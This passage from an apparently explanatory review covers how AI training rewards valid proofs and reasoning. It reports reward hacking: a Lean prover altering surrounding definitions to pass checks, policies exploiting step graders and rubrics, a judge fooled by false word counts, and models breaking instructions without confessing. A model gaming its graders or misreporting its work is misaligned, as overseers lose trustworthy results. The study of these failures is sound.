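where $F$ is 1 if $s$ is a faithful translation of $x$, $V$ is 1 if $y$ proves $s$, and each is otherwise 0. The kernel establishes $V$, but a person or a model has to judge $F$. The reward $R$ comes from the grading program, which may pay out even when $V$ is 0, for example because it overlooks an extra assumption in the proof.

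### Machine-checked results of 2026

Machine checking works very well when the statement is right and the grading is sound. In 2026 it helped settle the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns a type of logic problem called 3-SAT. Each problem is a list of conditions on $n$ true-or-false variables, with at most three variables per condition, and the task is to find out whether any of the $2^n$ possible assignments satisfies them all. According to the hypothesis, every algorithm needs at least $2^{\delta n}$ steps on the hardest problems, for some fixed $\delta$ above zero.

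OpenAI and Anthropic both announced in October that their internal models had refuted the hypothesis. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than $n$, so for any $\delta > 0$ it takes fewer than $2^{\delta n}$ steps once $n$ is large enough. A Claude model found the core of the algorithm without human input, and AI models wrote a version of the proof in Lean.

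The kernel checked the Lean version, not the published paper. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) cites Anthropic's statement that AI models compared the two, without a mechanical check. The headline is a little misleading, since the kernel's check doesn't depend on any AI model's opinion. But a reader who wants to know whether the paper's argument is correct has to trust that comparison or repeat it.

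The computer scientist Stefan Szeider examined the formal statement of OpenAI's proof in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*. He found that it correctly expresses the intended result, but with a weaker bound than the paper's. Suppose, with invented bounds, that a paper proves that $2^{n/\log n}$ steps are enough, while the Lean theorem proves it only for $2^{n/\log\log n}$. The Lean bound allows a slower algorithm, but both bounds eventually fall below $2^{\delta n}$, so either would refute the hypothesis. The actual mismatch doesn't affect the main conclusion either, but Szeider had to read the formal statement to find that out.

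The history of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture shows what the kernel adds to human review. The conjecture implies that, on most random inputs, a quantum computer can't answer a yes-or-no question with exponentially fewer reads of the data than a classical computer needs. Scott Aaronson reports in *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)* that Nathan Keller and Ohad Klein announced a proof in 2019 but retracted it after another mathematician found an apparently fatal flaw in one lemma. The kernel would have rejected a proof with a gap like that. In November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence used an AI system to prove the conjecture, this time with a Lean certificate.

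In September, Quanta Magazine reported another result checked in Lean, a proof by OpenAI's agents that the Navier-Stokes equations for fluid flow can "blow up", which resolved one of the six remaining Millennium Prize Problems. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* includes new limits on how densely spheres can fill space, and noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* reports that all ten have Lean certificates.

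We can't infer from these proofs how the companies trained their models. The developers might have used Lean to reward a model throughout training, or only to check the finished proof. We need accounts of the training itself to see what happens when Lean provides the reward.

### When the grading program checks too little

The LongCat team at Meituan, a Chinese technology company, gives such an account in *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026). The team trained a 560-billion-parameter model to write Lean proofs and rewarded a proof when Lean reported no errors or unfinished parts and the theorem in the model's file matched the one in the problem. Around the 80th step of training, the pass rate rose suddenly.

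The team found that the grading program checked the theorem but not the material around it. A difficult proof may require extra definitions and lemmas, so a model must be able to add them. But a theorem's meaning depends on the definitions it uses, and a proof establishes the theorem only if its assumptions are true. The model had learned to produce files that passed both checks without proving the original theorem.

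To repair the reward, the team wrote a program that splits each file into its grammatical parts and checks them all for illegitimate changes. They resumed training from step 80 with the new check, then compared the model from step 100 of the original run with the one from step 96 of the repaired run on 1,024 training cases.

| Checks that the proof passes | Model trained with the faulty reward | Model trained with the repaired reward |
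|---|---|---|
| Lean reports no errors or gaps | 1,003 (97.9%) | 715 (69.8%) |
| The theorem also matches | 999 (97.6%) | 702 (68.6%) |
| The rest of the file is also legitimate | 286 (27.9%) | 499 (48.7%) |

The repaired model wrote 499 valid proofs, 74% more than the exploiting model's 286, although the first two rows alone suggest that the repair made the model much worse. Only 29% of the exploiting model's apparent successes were real, compared with 71% of the repaired model's. Comparing the theorems caught almost none of the invalid proofs, because the model had usually left the theorem alone and changed something else.

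The faulty reward probably also made the model slower to learn real proofs. The team used a variant of GRPO, which gives no training signal on a problem when every attempt gets the same reward. If each attempt independently has a 97.6% chance of passing, eight attempts at a problem will all pass about 82% of the time. When they do, a real proof among them gets no more credit than the invalid ones.

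The repair didn't remove all the exploits. Of the 702 proofs by the repaired model that passed the old checks, 203 failed the new one. The repair trained the model for only 16 steps, and on a problem the model can't solve, an invalid proof gets no less reward than a failed attempt without an exploit. The new check may also miss exploits that the team hasn't discovered, so fewer than the 499 proofs that passed it could be valid.

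The comparison shows that the repaired reward led to more valid proofs than the faulty one. The team didn't publish the same counts for the step-80 model, so we can't tell whether the faulty reward made valid proofs rarer after step 80. Training on the faulty reward may have reduced the model's ability to write valid proofs or only stopped that ability from improving.

In an earlier case, the fault was in Lean itself. A bug in versions before 4.20.0 sometimes caused Lean to report success for a theorem that the kernel had never checked. Ammanamanchi and colleagues note that at least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a 2025 model, depended on this bug. The missing check was simply to have Lean list the assumptions behind each finished theorem.

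Bodla and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, ran that check on every successful proof by the 7-billion-parameter version of the model. On 659 problems from PutnamBench, a collection based on a university competition, the model appeared to solve 13 with 32 attempts per problem and 18 with 128. Removing proofs that rested on an unproved placeholder lowered the totals to 9 and 10, so quadrupling the number of attempts added one real solution rather than five.

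Bodla and Yang checked two other provers, Goedel-Prover-V2 and Kimina-Prover, and found no proofs that exploited a loophole. The developers of both had also used reinforcement learning with feedback from Lean, so Ammanamanchi and colleagues go too far in concluding that provers trained this way will find and exploit any loophole that increases reward. Some models may never find a particular loophole, but a developer can't know in advance which ones will, and the audit takes little enough compute to run on every proof.

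### A valid proof of the wrong statement

Even a perfect grading program can reward a proof of something other than the original problem. One example comes from an early version of CombiBench, a collection of combinatorics problems in Lean. The problem concerns an endless repeating sequence of the letters a and b. A number $N$ is a period if every letter matches the one $N$ places later, so abababab… has periods 2, 4, 6 and so on. The problem takes $N$ to be the smallest period, assumes it is larger than $2^n$, and asks for a proof that at least $n$ patterns of letters have a certain property.

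The translator expressed "smallest" by assuming that no number below $N$ is a period. But the numbers below $N$ include zero, which is always a period because moving zero places along leads to the same letter. No sequence can therefore satisfy the assumption. Any conclusion follows from a contradiction, so the kernel would correctly accept a short proof that has nothing to do with patterns of letters. It would accept the same proof if the number of patterns in the theorem were a million times larger. To fix the statement, the translator only has to exclude zero.

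A missing assumption can also make a formal statement impossible to prove. Another CombiBench problem is to show that, for any 997 different points in a plane, the midpoints of all the pairs include at least 1,991 different points. The first formal version didn't require the 997 points to be different. If they are all in the same place, there is only one midpoint, so the statement is false. The maintainers of CombiBench have since corrected both problems.

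Ammanamanchi and colleagues looked for such defects in 13 variants of five widely used problem collections, about 10,000 problems in total. Their automatic checkers produced 4,833 findings, 398 of which came with a certificate that Lean can verify, such as a counterexample to the theorem or a proof that its assumptions contradict each other.

These numbers don't give an error rate, because the variants overlap, so the same defect can count several times, and one problem can trigger several checkers. Half of the certified findings, 199, were axioms in a single collection, ProverBench. Most of the other findings are warnings about arithmetic that may be harmless. In Lean, dividing by zero gives zero, and so does subtracting 3 from 2 if both are natural numbers. So "if $a - b = 0$, then $a = b$" looks true but is false for natural numbers in Lean. A checker flags such a subtraction unless it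 can prove that the number being subtracted is never the larger one, and sometimes a person can see that it never is.

Defects in the problem statements can make a prover look worse or better than it is. Ammanamanchi and colleagues took 20 problems with certified defects that made them impossible to prove. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B and Kimina-Prover-8B solved none of them. After the researchers corrected the statements, the models solved 3 and 2 respectively. In another collection, ProofNet, some statements were weaker than the original problems and so easier to prove, and the models' pass rates fell when the researchers used a corrected version.

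The two effects can cancel out in a prover's overall score and still distort comparisons between provers. Suppose that out of 100 problems, 10 are impossible, 10 are trivial and 80 are sound. A prover that solves half of the sound problems scores 50% overall, which matches its rate on the sound ones. But a prover that solves 90% of the sound problems scores 82%, and one that solves 10% scores 18%, so the gap between them shrinks from 80 points to 64.

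Statements that are impossible to prove may matter more in training than in testing. Normally they waste computation, because every attempt fails and earns the same reward. But if the grading program has a loophole, the only attempts that earn anything are the ones that use it. Including impossible statements in the training problems could therefore teach a model to exploit the loophole.

Weak statements can also mislead training on their own. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write programs in Dafny, a language whose verifier proves that a program meets a formal specification. The average reward on tasks kept out of training rose from 2.2% to as much as 58.1%. Tan read some of the programs and found that many specifications were too weak. One task was about packing cowbells, but its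 specification required only that the answer not be negative, so a program that always returned 0 passed. Other specifications contained a function that already computed the answer, so the model only had to call it.

The verifier was correct in these cases, since the programs met their specifications. Tan examined only five tasks at each checkpoint, so we don't know how much of the increase came from cases like these. He then had Claude Opus 4.5 rate a larger set of 2,334 tasks and kept the 1,149 that seemed faithful, not too revealing and not too easy. On these tasks, the reward peaked at 24.7% and ended at 9.7%. Removing easy tasks, not just defective ones, must account for some of that drop.

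### Who checks the statement?

A formal statement is faithful to a problem in much the way a translation is faithful to its source, so rewarding faithful statements requires a grader that can compare meanings. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested language models on 92 problems with known errors or corrections. GPT-5.2 found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its warnings were correct. It is therefore useful for deciding which statements a person should read, but as an automatic filter it would discard many good problems.

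The LongCat team also trained its model to write formal statements. With feedback from Lean and a second model that judges meaning, it produced at least one acceptable statement in eight attempts for 97% to 100% of problems, depending on the collection. But the team had used the same kinds of check to select the training data, so these scores partly measure how well the model learned to satisfy the judging model.

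People can do better when they have only one important statement to check, as Szeider did for OpenAI's theorem. A statement is usually much shorter than its proof, and a reader who has checked the statement can rely on the kernel to check the proof. Even so, Tan notes that a team of expert mathematicians needed a month to translate a single theorem for the Liquid Tensor Experiment, a project to formalise a result by Peter Scholze. Nobody can spend that long on each of the thousands of statements in a training set.

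A surprisingly easy proof sometimes reveals a bad translation. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe how Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, found a trivial proof of a formal version of one of Paul Erdős's open problems. Nobody had noticed until then that the formal statement was weaker than what Erdős had intended. Developers could have someone reread any supposedly hard statement that a model proves in a few lines.

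### What validity leaves out

The kernel accepts or rejects a proof regardless of whether the proof helps anyone understand the theorem. For example, one proof of the formula $1 + 2 + \dots + n = n(n+1)/2$ checks it for $n = 1$ and then shows that if it holds for one number, it also holds for the next. Another proof writes the sum forwards, then backwards underneath. Each of the $n$ columns adds up to $n + 1$, so twice the sum is $n(n+1)$. Both proofs are valid, but many people would say that only the second explains where the formula comes from.

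Mathematicians value proofs that people can absorb. In *Sensitivity Conjecture resolved*, Aaronson said Hao Huang's proof was hundreds of thousands or even millions of times harder to find than to fully grasp. He also valued that Huang had proved a stronger statement than the original conjecture, with further consequences.

Some of the AI proofs of 2026 are much harder to understand. Hexagon, the website that hosts Anthropic's 3-SAT paper, labels the text as primarily AI-generated and lists human understanding as "some parts". Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that researchers posted simpler proofs within days, which would have been pointless if they only wanted a valid proof. After an OpenAI model disproved another well-known conjecture, the mathematician Thomas Bloom wrote that people still had a vital role in digesting and improving the proof (Scientific American,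 *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*).

A valid theorem may also be less useful than it sounds. Szeider calculated that OpenAI's best algorithm for 3-SAT tries every possibility unless the problem has at least $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. The theorem still refutes the hypothesis, which concerns what happens as problems grow without limit, but it won't help anyone solve a real problem faster.

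None of the rewards described so far measures how well a proof explains its theorem. Kim and Yun reward individual steps as well as complete proofs, but they count a step as sound if Lean accepts it, even if it contributes nothing to the final argument. Rewarding short proofs may not help, because the shortest proof in Lean is often a single command that makes the computer search for the argument, which can leave a reader with no idea why the theorem is true.

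A developer could ask mathematicians to rate how well a proof explains its theorem, but a model might then learn to write proofs that merely feel illuminating. A better test may be what readers can do after studying the proof, such as prove a related theorem. Cao and Xie scored summaries in a similar way, by how well a solver could continue from them. This would at least reward proofs that teach something, though a reader can learn to reuse a technique without seeing why it works.

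## Can training reward the standard itself?

Lean can check only proofs written in Lean, and most proofs, summaries and descriptions are in ordinary language. To reward their validity or accuracy, a developer needs another grader, such as a person, a model trained on people's judgments, or a program that checks small pieces of the work. Each of these has worked in some experiments, but models have also learned to get high scores from such graders without meeting the standard.

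### Grading the steps

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) is an early comparison between rewarding answers and rewarding steps. The study used a 70-billion-parameter language model and GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems with whole-number answers. It measured how often the final answer was wrong and how often a right answer came with at least one step that human annotators judged wrong.

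They also trained two kinds of reward model. For the outcome-trained kind, every step in a solution counted as correct if the final answer was right. For the step-trained kind, annotators marked the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions, and only the steps before it counted as correct. In the test, the language model wrote 96 solutions to each problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model chose among them.

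| How the language model learned | How the system chose a solution | Wrong final answer | Right answer with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Reward for final answers | Outcome-trained reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | Outcome-trained reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
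| Imitating human solutions | Step-trained reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Imitating human solutions hardly changed the number of wrong answers but greatly reduced wrong steps. The outcome-trained reward model was almost as good at avoiding wrong steps as the step-trained one. Its predictions even agreed more closely with the annotators' step labels than with the outcome labels it was trained on. This may be because lucky answers are rare on GSM8K, so looking for bad steps is a good way to predict wrong answers. Uesato and colleagues warn that the effect may be specific to this dataset. The error rates are also rough, since the 12.4% in the table would be 2.1% if both annotators had to find a mistake and 22.8% if one was enough.

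In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison at OpenAI with harder problems and far more labels. Annotators judged 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions. The reward model trained on these judgments estimated the probability that each step was correct and multiplied these probabilities to score the whole solution. If nine steps get 0.98 and one gets 0.1, the solution scores only 0.08.

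This reward model picked a solution with the right answer for 78.2% of the test problems when given many solutions to each. On recent science and maths exams, it was right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for an outcome-trained reward model. The two had been trained on different solutions, so the researchers also ran a smaller experiment that trained both kinds on the same ones, and the step labels still gave better results.

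However, Lightman and colleagues deliberately didn't train the model that wrote the solutions, and they judged the chosen solutions only by their final answers. Their experiment shows that step labels make a reward model better at picking out right answers, but not that a policy trained to score well with that reward model would reason more validly.

Since then, researchers have mostly tried to make step labels easier to obtain. *LeanPRM* (2026) describes several methods that score a step by having a model continue from it many times and counting how often it reaches the right answer. This partly turns process supervision back into an outcome signal. For example, a student who has crossed out the 6s in 16/64 will get 1/4 every time, so that invalid step would get a perfect score. *LeanPRM* instead takes its labels from Lean and uses them to train a grader that reads ordinary language.

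Outcome labels can still be useful if the grader has to reason about the solution before predicting whether the answer is right. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a 4-billion-parameter grader trained this way on only 3,200 solutions scored 77.7 out of 100 on a test of finding mistaken steps, well above earlier graders trained on outcomes.

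### A grader for proofs and a grader for its reports

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write proofs in ordinary language, where there is often no final answer to check. They first trained a grader. Mathematicians gave model-written proofs a score of 1 if they were complete and rigorous, 0.5 if they were sound apart from minor errors or omissions, and 0 if they were fatally flawed. The grader had to list a proof's flaws and then predict this score. For a true score of $s$ and a prediction of $s'$, it earned $1 - |s' - s|$.

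A grader that gives a bad proof the right score gets this reward in full even if the flaws it lists don't exist. The researchers therefore had mathematicians rate the grader's reports, and used the ratings to train a second grader to check whether the reported flaws exist and whether they justify the score. They then multiplied the first grader's reward by the second grader's rating. The second grader's average rating rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the first grader's predicted scores remained as accurate as before. Ratings by mathematicians would be stronger evidence of improvement, since the first grader was trained to raise the second grader's rating.

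Next, they trained the proof writer, using the first grader's score as its reward. When they asked the writer to assess its own proofs, it tended to call them correct even when the grader easily found flaws. So they made it add a self-assessment to every proof and rewarded both parts:

$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,\big(1 - |s' - s|\big)\,m.$$

Here $s$ is the grader's score for the proof, $s'$ is the score the writer gives itself, and $m$ is a rating of how well the self-assessment identifies real flaws. The table shows the reward when $m$ is 1.

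| Grader's score for the proof | Writer claims 1 | Writer claims 0.5 | Writer claims 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.24 |

A writer that produces a flawed proof gets a higher reward if it reports the flaw, and a still higher one if it fixes the proof before finishing. But this only holds for flaws that the grader also finds. If the grader misses a fatal flaw and scores the proof 1, a writer that reports the flaw and scores its own proof 0 gets a reward of 0.76 instead of 1.

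As the writer improves, its mistakes get harder to find, and the grader needs new examples to learn from. Shao and colleagues automated the labelling by running the first grader many times on each new proof and having the second grader check the flaws it reported. If the second grader confirmed enough of the reports that gave the lowest score, the proof got that score. If it confirmed no flaws in any report, the proof got 1. The researchers discarded unclear cases or sent them to mathematicians.

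Repetition helps because a grader that finds a subtle flaw only 20% of the time has a 97% chance of finding it at least once in 16 independent readings. It doesn't help with a flaw the grader can never detect, and the proof would still score a 1 after any number of readings. In the last two rounds of training, the automatic labels replaced the mathematicians' labels entirely, and in spot checks they agreed well with expert judgment.

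Mathematicians marked the finished system's best proofs. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. These marks are good evidence that a policy trained on a model's verdicts can learn to write valid proofs, because the mathematicians weren't the graders it had been trained to satisfy.

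The contest results don't show which part of the method was responsible. The researchers didn't compare them with results from the same model trained on final answers alone, or trained without the second grader or the self-assessments. The system also used a great deal of computation on each problem, starting with 64 proofs and 64 assessments of each, then revising for up to 16 rounds. On another set of 91 problems, its proofs scored higher than those of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but DeepSeek's own grader marked them and may well have favoured a model trained to satisfy it.

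### Reasoning that a program can check

A program can replace the model grader if the reasoning consists of claims that can be checked against known answers. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, did this for chess. They first had language models imitate 10,000 analyses in a fixed format. Each analysis discussed three possible moves, stating for example what each move captured, how play might continue and the player's chance of winning, and then chose one. Because each claim was in a predictable place, a program could extract it and compare it with the rules of chess or the output of Stockfish, a strong chess engine.

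They then compared a reward for good moves alone with one for both good moves and accurate claims. The second gave extra weight to the kinds of claim the model still got wrong most often.

| Model and training | Best move found | Average error in win chance | Chosen move is the one its analysis rates highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, imitation only | 21.2% | 31.0 points | 96.1% |
| Then reward for moves | 53.4% | 45.2 points | 72.1% |
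| Or reward for moves and claims | 53.6% | 21.8 points | 97.8% |
| Llama-8B, imitation only | 21.5% | 34.6 points | 97.8% |
| Then reward for moves | 54.1% | 73.2 points | 31.2% |
| Or reward for moves and claims | 54.5% | 28.6 points | 98.5% |

When rewarded only for its moves, the Llama model found far more of the best moves, but its analysis became less accurate than if it had written 50% every time. In nearly 70% of positions, it chose a move that it had rated below another in its own analysis.

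The experiment by Chen and colleagues on altered arithmetic rules had no baseline from before reinforcement learning. This one does, so it shows that outcome training eroded a style of analysis. The models had only just learned that style by imitation, and the reward for moves gave them no reason to keep it.

Rewarding accurate claims corrected the analysis but hardly improved the moves. The models may have chosen their moves mostly without using the analysis, in which case even accurate claims wouldn't explain the choice. True statements about a position may also not make a good argument for a move.

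Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern on GSM8K with a much smaller model. Rewarding only the answer raised accuracy from 44.6% to 76.0%, but the share of solutions whose final answer matched their own reasoning fell from 82.1% to 62.1%. With a reward for the steps as well, accuracy was 76.3% and the share rose to 88.9%. According to the abstract, rewarding only the answer also made the arithmetic in the steps worse, but in the published figures it improved slightly, from 63.8% correct to 65.8%. Rewarding the steps raised this to 90.5%.

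The method needs a way to check each claim, and few tasks have one as reliable as a chess engine. It also tests the models on much the same claims that it rewards. Three language models that graded the chess reasoning preferred the claim-trained versions at equal accuracy, but the models used for comparison had never learned the fixed format, which may account for some of the preference.

### When clear reasoning and right answers compete

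A developer can reward reasoning that others can follow instead of checking each claim. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of this called REMUL. A "speaker" model reasons its way to an answer. The researchers cut its reasoning off after 25%, 50% and 75% of the text and have three other models continue from each cut. The speaker earns a point each time one of them reaches the speaker's answer, right or wrong, for a maximum of nine.

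The researchers tested whether the reasoning revealed what had influenced the speaker. They gave each question a hint in which the user suggested an answer. When the hint changed the speaker's answer, they checked whether the speaker's explanation mentioned it. The table shows Qwen3-14B's results, averaged over four collections of reasoning problems.

| Training | Accuracy | Mentions the hint |
|---|---|---|
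| None | 51.3% | 65.9% |
| Reward for right answers | 54.0% | 63.6% |
| Reward for reasoning others can follow | 48.1% | 69.9% |
| Sum of both rewards | 49.8% | 63.7% |
| REMUL | 53.0% | 68.4% |

Training on either reward alone improved what that reward measured and worsened the other measure. Training on the sum of the two gave worse results on both measures than no training. Sivakumaran and colleagues attribute this to a conflict between the rewards, but the way the rewards were weighted may also have contributed. A right answer earned only three extra points, so a wrong answer that the other models reached all nine times got 9, while a right answer that they reached five times got 8.

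REMUL avoids the sum by training in two stages. The speaker first learns from the reward for reasoning that other models can follow. The researchers then train it to imitate correct answers, using a small set of added parameters and ignoring the reasoning text. This recovered the lost accuracy and kept more than half of the improvement in mentioning hints. The gains are only about two points on each measure, though, and the reward doesn't check validity, so three models might all follow a solution that crosses out the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4.

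### Right verdicts for bad reasons

Like the models they grade, grader models can reach the right answer for the wrong reasons. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied models that compare two responses and explain which is better. In one example, a user asked for advertisements of at most 100 characters for a game called Tips. Response A never named the game and went over the limit. OpenAI's o3 noticed both problems and chose B. The smaller o3-mini also chose B, but because of its emoji, clear labels and a heading that claimed the text was under 100 characters.

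Both graders would get full marks on a test that only checks verdicts. Wang and colleagues therefore measured how many of the human experts' specific reasons each grader also gave. Across their test set, o3 and o3-mini chose the better response about equally often, but o3-mini's score for reasons was almost 50% lower. Even the best of 19 models matched only about 40% of the experts' reasons, though some of the models' other reasons may also have been good.

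They then trained graders with two rewards. With a reward for correct verdicts alone, the match between the grader's reasons and the experts' fell from 25% to 21%. The share of the grader's reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. With a reward that also required matching reasons, the match rose to 37% and one-sided praise almost disappeared.

The better reasons also made the graders more accurate. A 14-billion-parameter grader averaged 82.9% on two difficult tests when trained with the combined reward, and 76.8% when rewarded for verdicts alone. The researchers also used larger graders of each kind to train another model, which scored 69% on creative writing with the combined-reward grader and 62% with the verdict-only grader. But rewarding only the reasons failed, because the grader learned to give verdicts that contradicted its reasoning.

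### The regress objection

All these methods replace one grader's verdict with another's, so a policy can still earn the reward with an invalid proof that the new grader accepts. Adding more graders to check the first doesn't solve this in principle, because each of them can also be wrong.

Rewarding the standard might even make matters worse. A model that grades the reasoning checks much more than an answer key, which covers only the final number, but it can be wrong about any of it, while the answer key is hard to game. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that learned step graders therefore bring back the gaming that automatic checks of the final answer had removed.

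In experiments, policies have earned high rewards by exploiting the grader. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained policies on competition problems with a step grader's score as the only reward. The policies scored above 0.9 but got fewer than 4% of the answers correct. *ScalePRM* (2025) reports that, without strict rules on answer format, some policies exploited the grader to reach a perfect reward within 50 to 100 training steps. In other runs, policies raised their scores by changing how many steps they divided a solution into.

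Rubrics, which break a standard into a list of points for a model to check, have similar problems. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* examined the points that a policy newly earned at each stage of training. When a weak grader scored answers to medical questions, the share of these points that three stronger models unanimously rejected rose from 39% to 65%. In these cases, the answer often met only part of a requirement or left the reader to infer a required statement.

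A much stronger grader made far fewer of these mistakes but didn't fix the rubric. Strong models preferred the trained policy when they judged answers with the rubric, but preferred the original model when they judged without it. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. The rubrics mostly listed things that an answer should include, so adding material could earn points, while an error that the rubric didn't mention lost no points.

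As with formal statements in Lean, someone still has to write a rubric that captures the standard.

The objection shows that training on a learned grader's verdicts isn't guaranteed to improve the work, but it doesn't show that such training usually makes the work worse. The result depends on whether it is easier for the policy to meet the standard or to exploit the grader's mistakes. Training on a model's verdicts produced both DeepSeek's contest proofs and the policies with fewer than 4% correct answers.

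### Is checking easier than producing?

One reason to expect graders to keep up is that checking is often easier than producing. Finding two numbers that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone can check that 83 × 97 works. If each grader in a chain has an easier job than the one before, the chain can end with a check simple enough to trust. In DeepSeek's system, the writer has to find a proof, the first grader has to find its flaws, and the second grader only has to check the flaws that the first one reported.

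The advantage is greatest when a grader reports a specific flaw. Given "line 7 divides by zero," the second grader knows where to look, but to confirm "this proof has no flaws," it must check every line. Unfortunately, wrongly accepting bad work is usually the more harmful mistake. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) derives this for best-of-N selection. If a grader wrongly rejects good answers, the developer mainly has to sample more answers, whereas wrongly accepted answers limit how accurate the selected answers can become.

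Suppose 30% of a model's answers are right, and a grader accepts 90% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones. Then 79% of the accepted answers are right. If the grader accepted every right answer, that share would rise only to 81%. If it instead accepted half as many wrong answers, the share would rise to 89%. If it accepted no wrong answers, the share would be 100%, even if it also rejected most of the right ones.

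Checking is also much harder for ordinary facts than for arithmetic. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *From Faithfulness to Correctness*, trained a grader for answers to everyday search-engine questions. For each sentence, the grader first judged whether the supporting documents backed it up and then reasoned about whether it was true. These checks matter because a document that gives 1949 as the publication date of *Nineteen Eighty-Four* can lead a model to say that George Orwell wrote the book that year, when he wrote it in 1948.

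Training policies with this grader and another that judged usefulness improved the correctness of their answers by up to 30%. Yet the grader was poor at finding false sentences. Its F1 score, which combines the share of false sentences it caught with the share of the sentences it flagged that were false, was 0.34 out of 1, compared with 0.32 for an ordinary sentence-by-sentence grader. A weak grader can therefore be useful in training, but it makes many mistakes that a policy can exploit.

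### Retraining the grader

A developer can also update the grader as the policy learns to exploit its weaknesses, as DeepSeek did. This doesn't always work. Lightman and colleagues repeatedly retrained the model that selected solutions for labelling, but the process was unstable and the resulting reward models were no better. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) describes a policy that learned to give trivial answers. The researchers stopped this by changing how they trained the step grader, but the policy then learned a different way to exploit the grader. The Lean prover in the previous section also kept some of its exploits after its developers repaired the check.

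Other methods try to make the grader harder to exploit from the start. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes randomly leaving out some of the rubric's points at each training step, so that a fixed template no longer earns the same reward every time. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) recommends using programs to check as many points as possible and showing a model grader only the evidence it needs for the rest. Neither method adds a requirement that the rubric's author forgot.

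Noticing gaming early also helps. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a testbed in which researchers plant known biases in a grader to study how a policy begins to exploit them.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* reports a warning sign that can be measured from the policy itself. The policy writes answers with the rubric in view, and the measure is how likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. This likelihood rose while training was improving the answers. With a weak grader, it levelled off or fell even though the training reward kept rising. In all four main runs, it peaked within 100 training steps of the point where the stronger reference models scored the answers highest. A developer could therefore use it to decide when to stop training without paying for those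 models.

### Rewarding confessions

A model in training often has information that its grader lacks, such as whether it took a shortcut. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to reward a model for revealing this. After the model answers a request, it writes a report that lists the instructions it should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the report only for honesty and completeness. This score never affects the reward for the original answer, so a model that was rewarded for cheating can keep that reward and earn another by reporting the cheating.

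This separation distinguishes confessions from DeepSeek's self-assessments. A DeepSeek proof writer that reports a flaw the grader missed loses reward, because the score it gives itself no longer matches the grader's. Under OpenAI's method, a model can earn more reward by reporting a flaw that nobody had noticed, if the judge accepts the evidence for it.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it in situations designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. That is a percentage of all cases, including those where the model behaved well, so the share of misbehaviour it failed to confess is higher. That share would be 11% if the model misbehaved in 40% of cases, and 44% if it misbehaved in 10%.

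The most relevant experiment for the regress objection used a deliberately weak judge to score both the answers and the confessions. The model had to write sentences with exact numbers of words. The judge was bad at counting, and the model learned to write the required number after each sentence whether or not the count was correct. As training continued, the judge got worse at spotting bad answers. But the confessions became more accurate under the same judge, and eventually the model admitted nearly all of its failures.

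*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains this by comparing the model's options at each stage. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming problem and a 50% chance of fooling the grader with a fake solution, so faking gets more reward on average. When the model then has to confess, it might also have a 50% chance of fooling the judge with a lie. But admitting the trick is easy, and the model can show the judge exactly what it did. An honest confession therefore gets more reward on average than a lie if the judge accepts honest confessions more than 50% of the time.

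The argument is persuasive for blatant cheating but weaker for subtle cheating. Suppose the judge detects a hidden shortcut 1% of the time but misreads an honest description of it 5% of the time. With a reward of 1 for an accepted confession, hiding the shortcut earns 0.99 on average and admitting it earns 0.95. A 5% bonus for disclosing a serious problem would raise the average reward for admitting it to almost 1.00, slightly more than for hiding it. But the bonus would also reward the model for inventing problems, so the judge would have to check that reported problems are real, as DeepSeek's second grader does.

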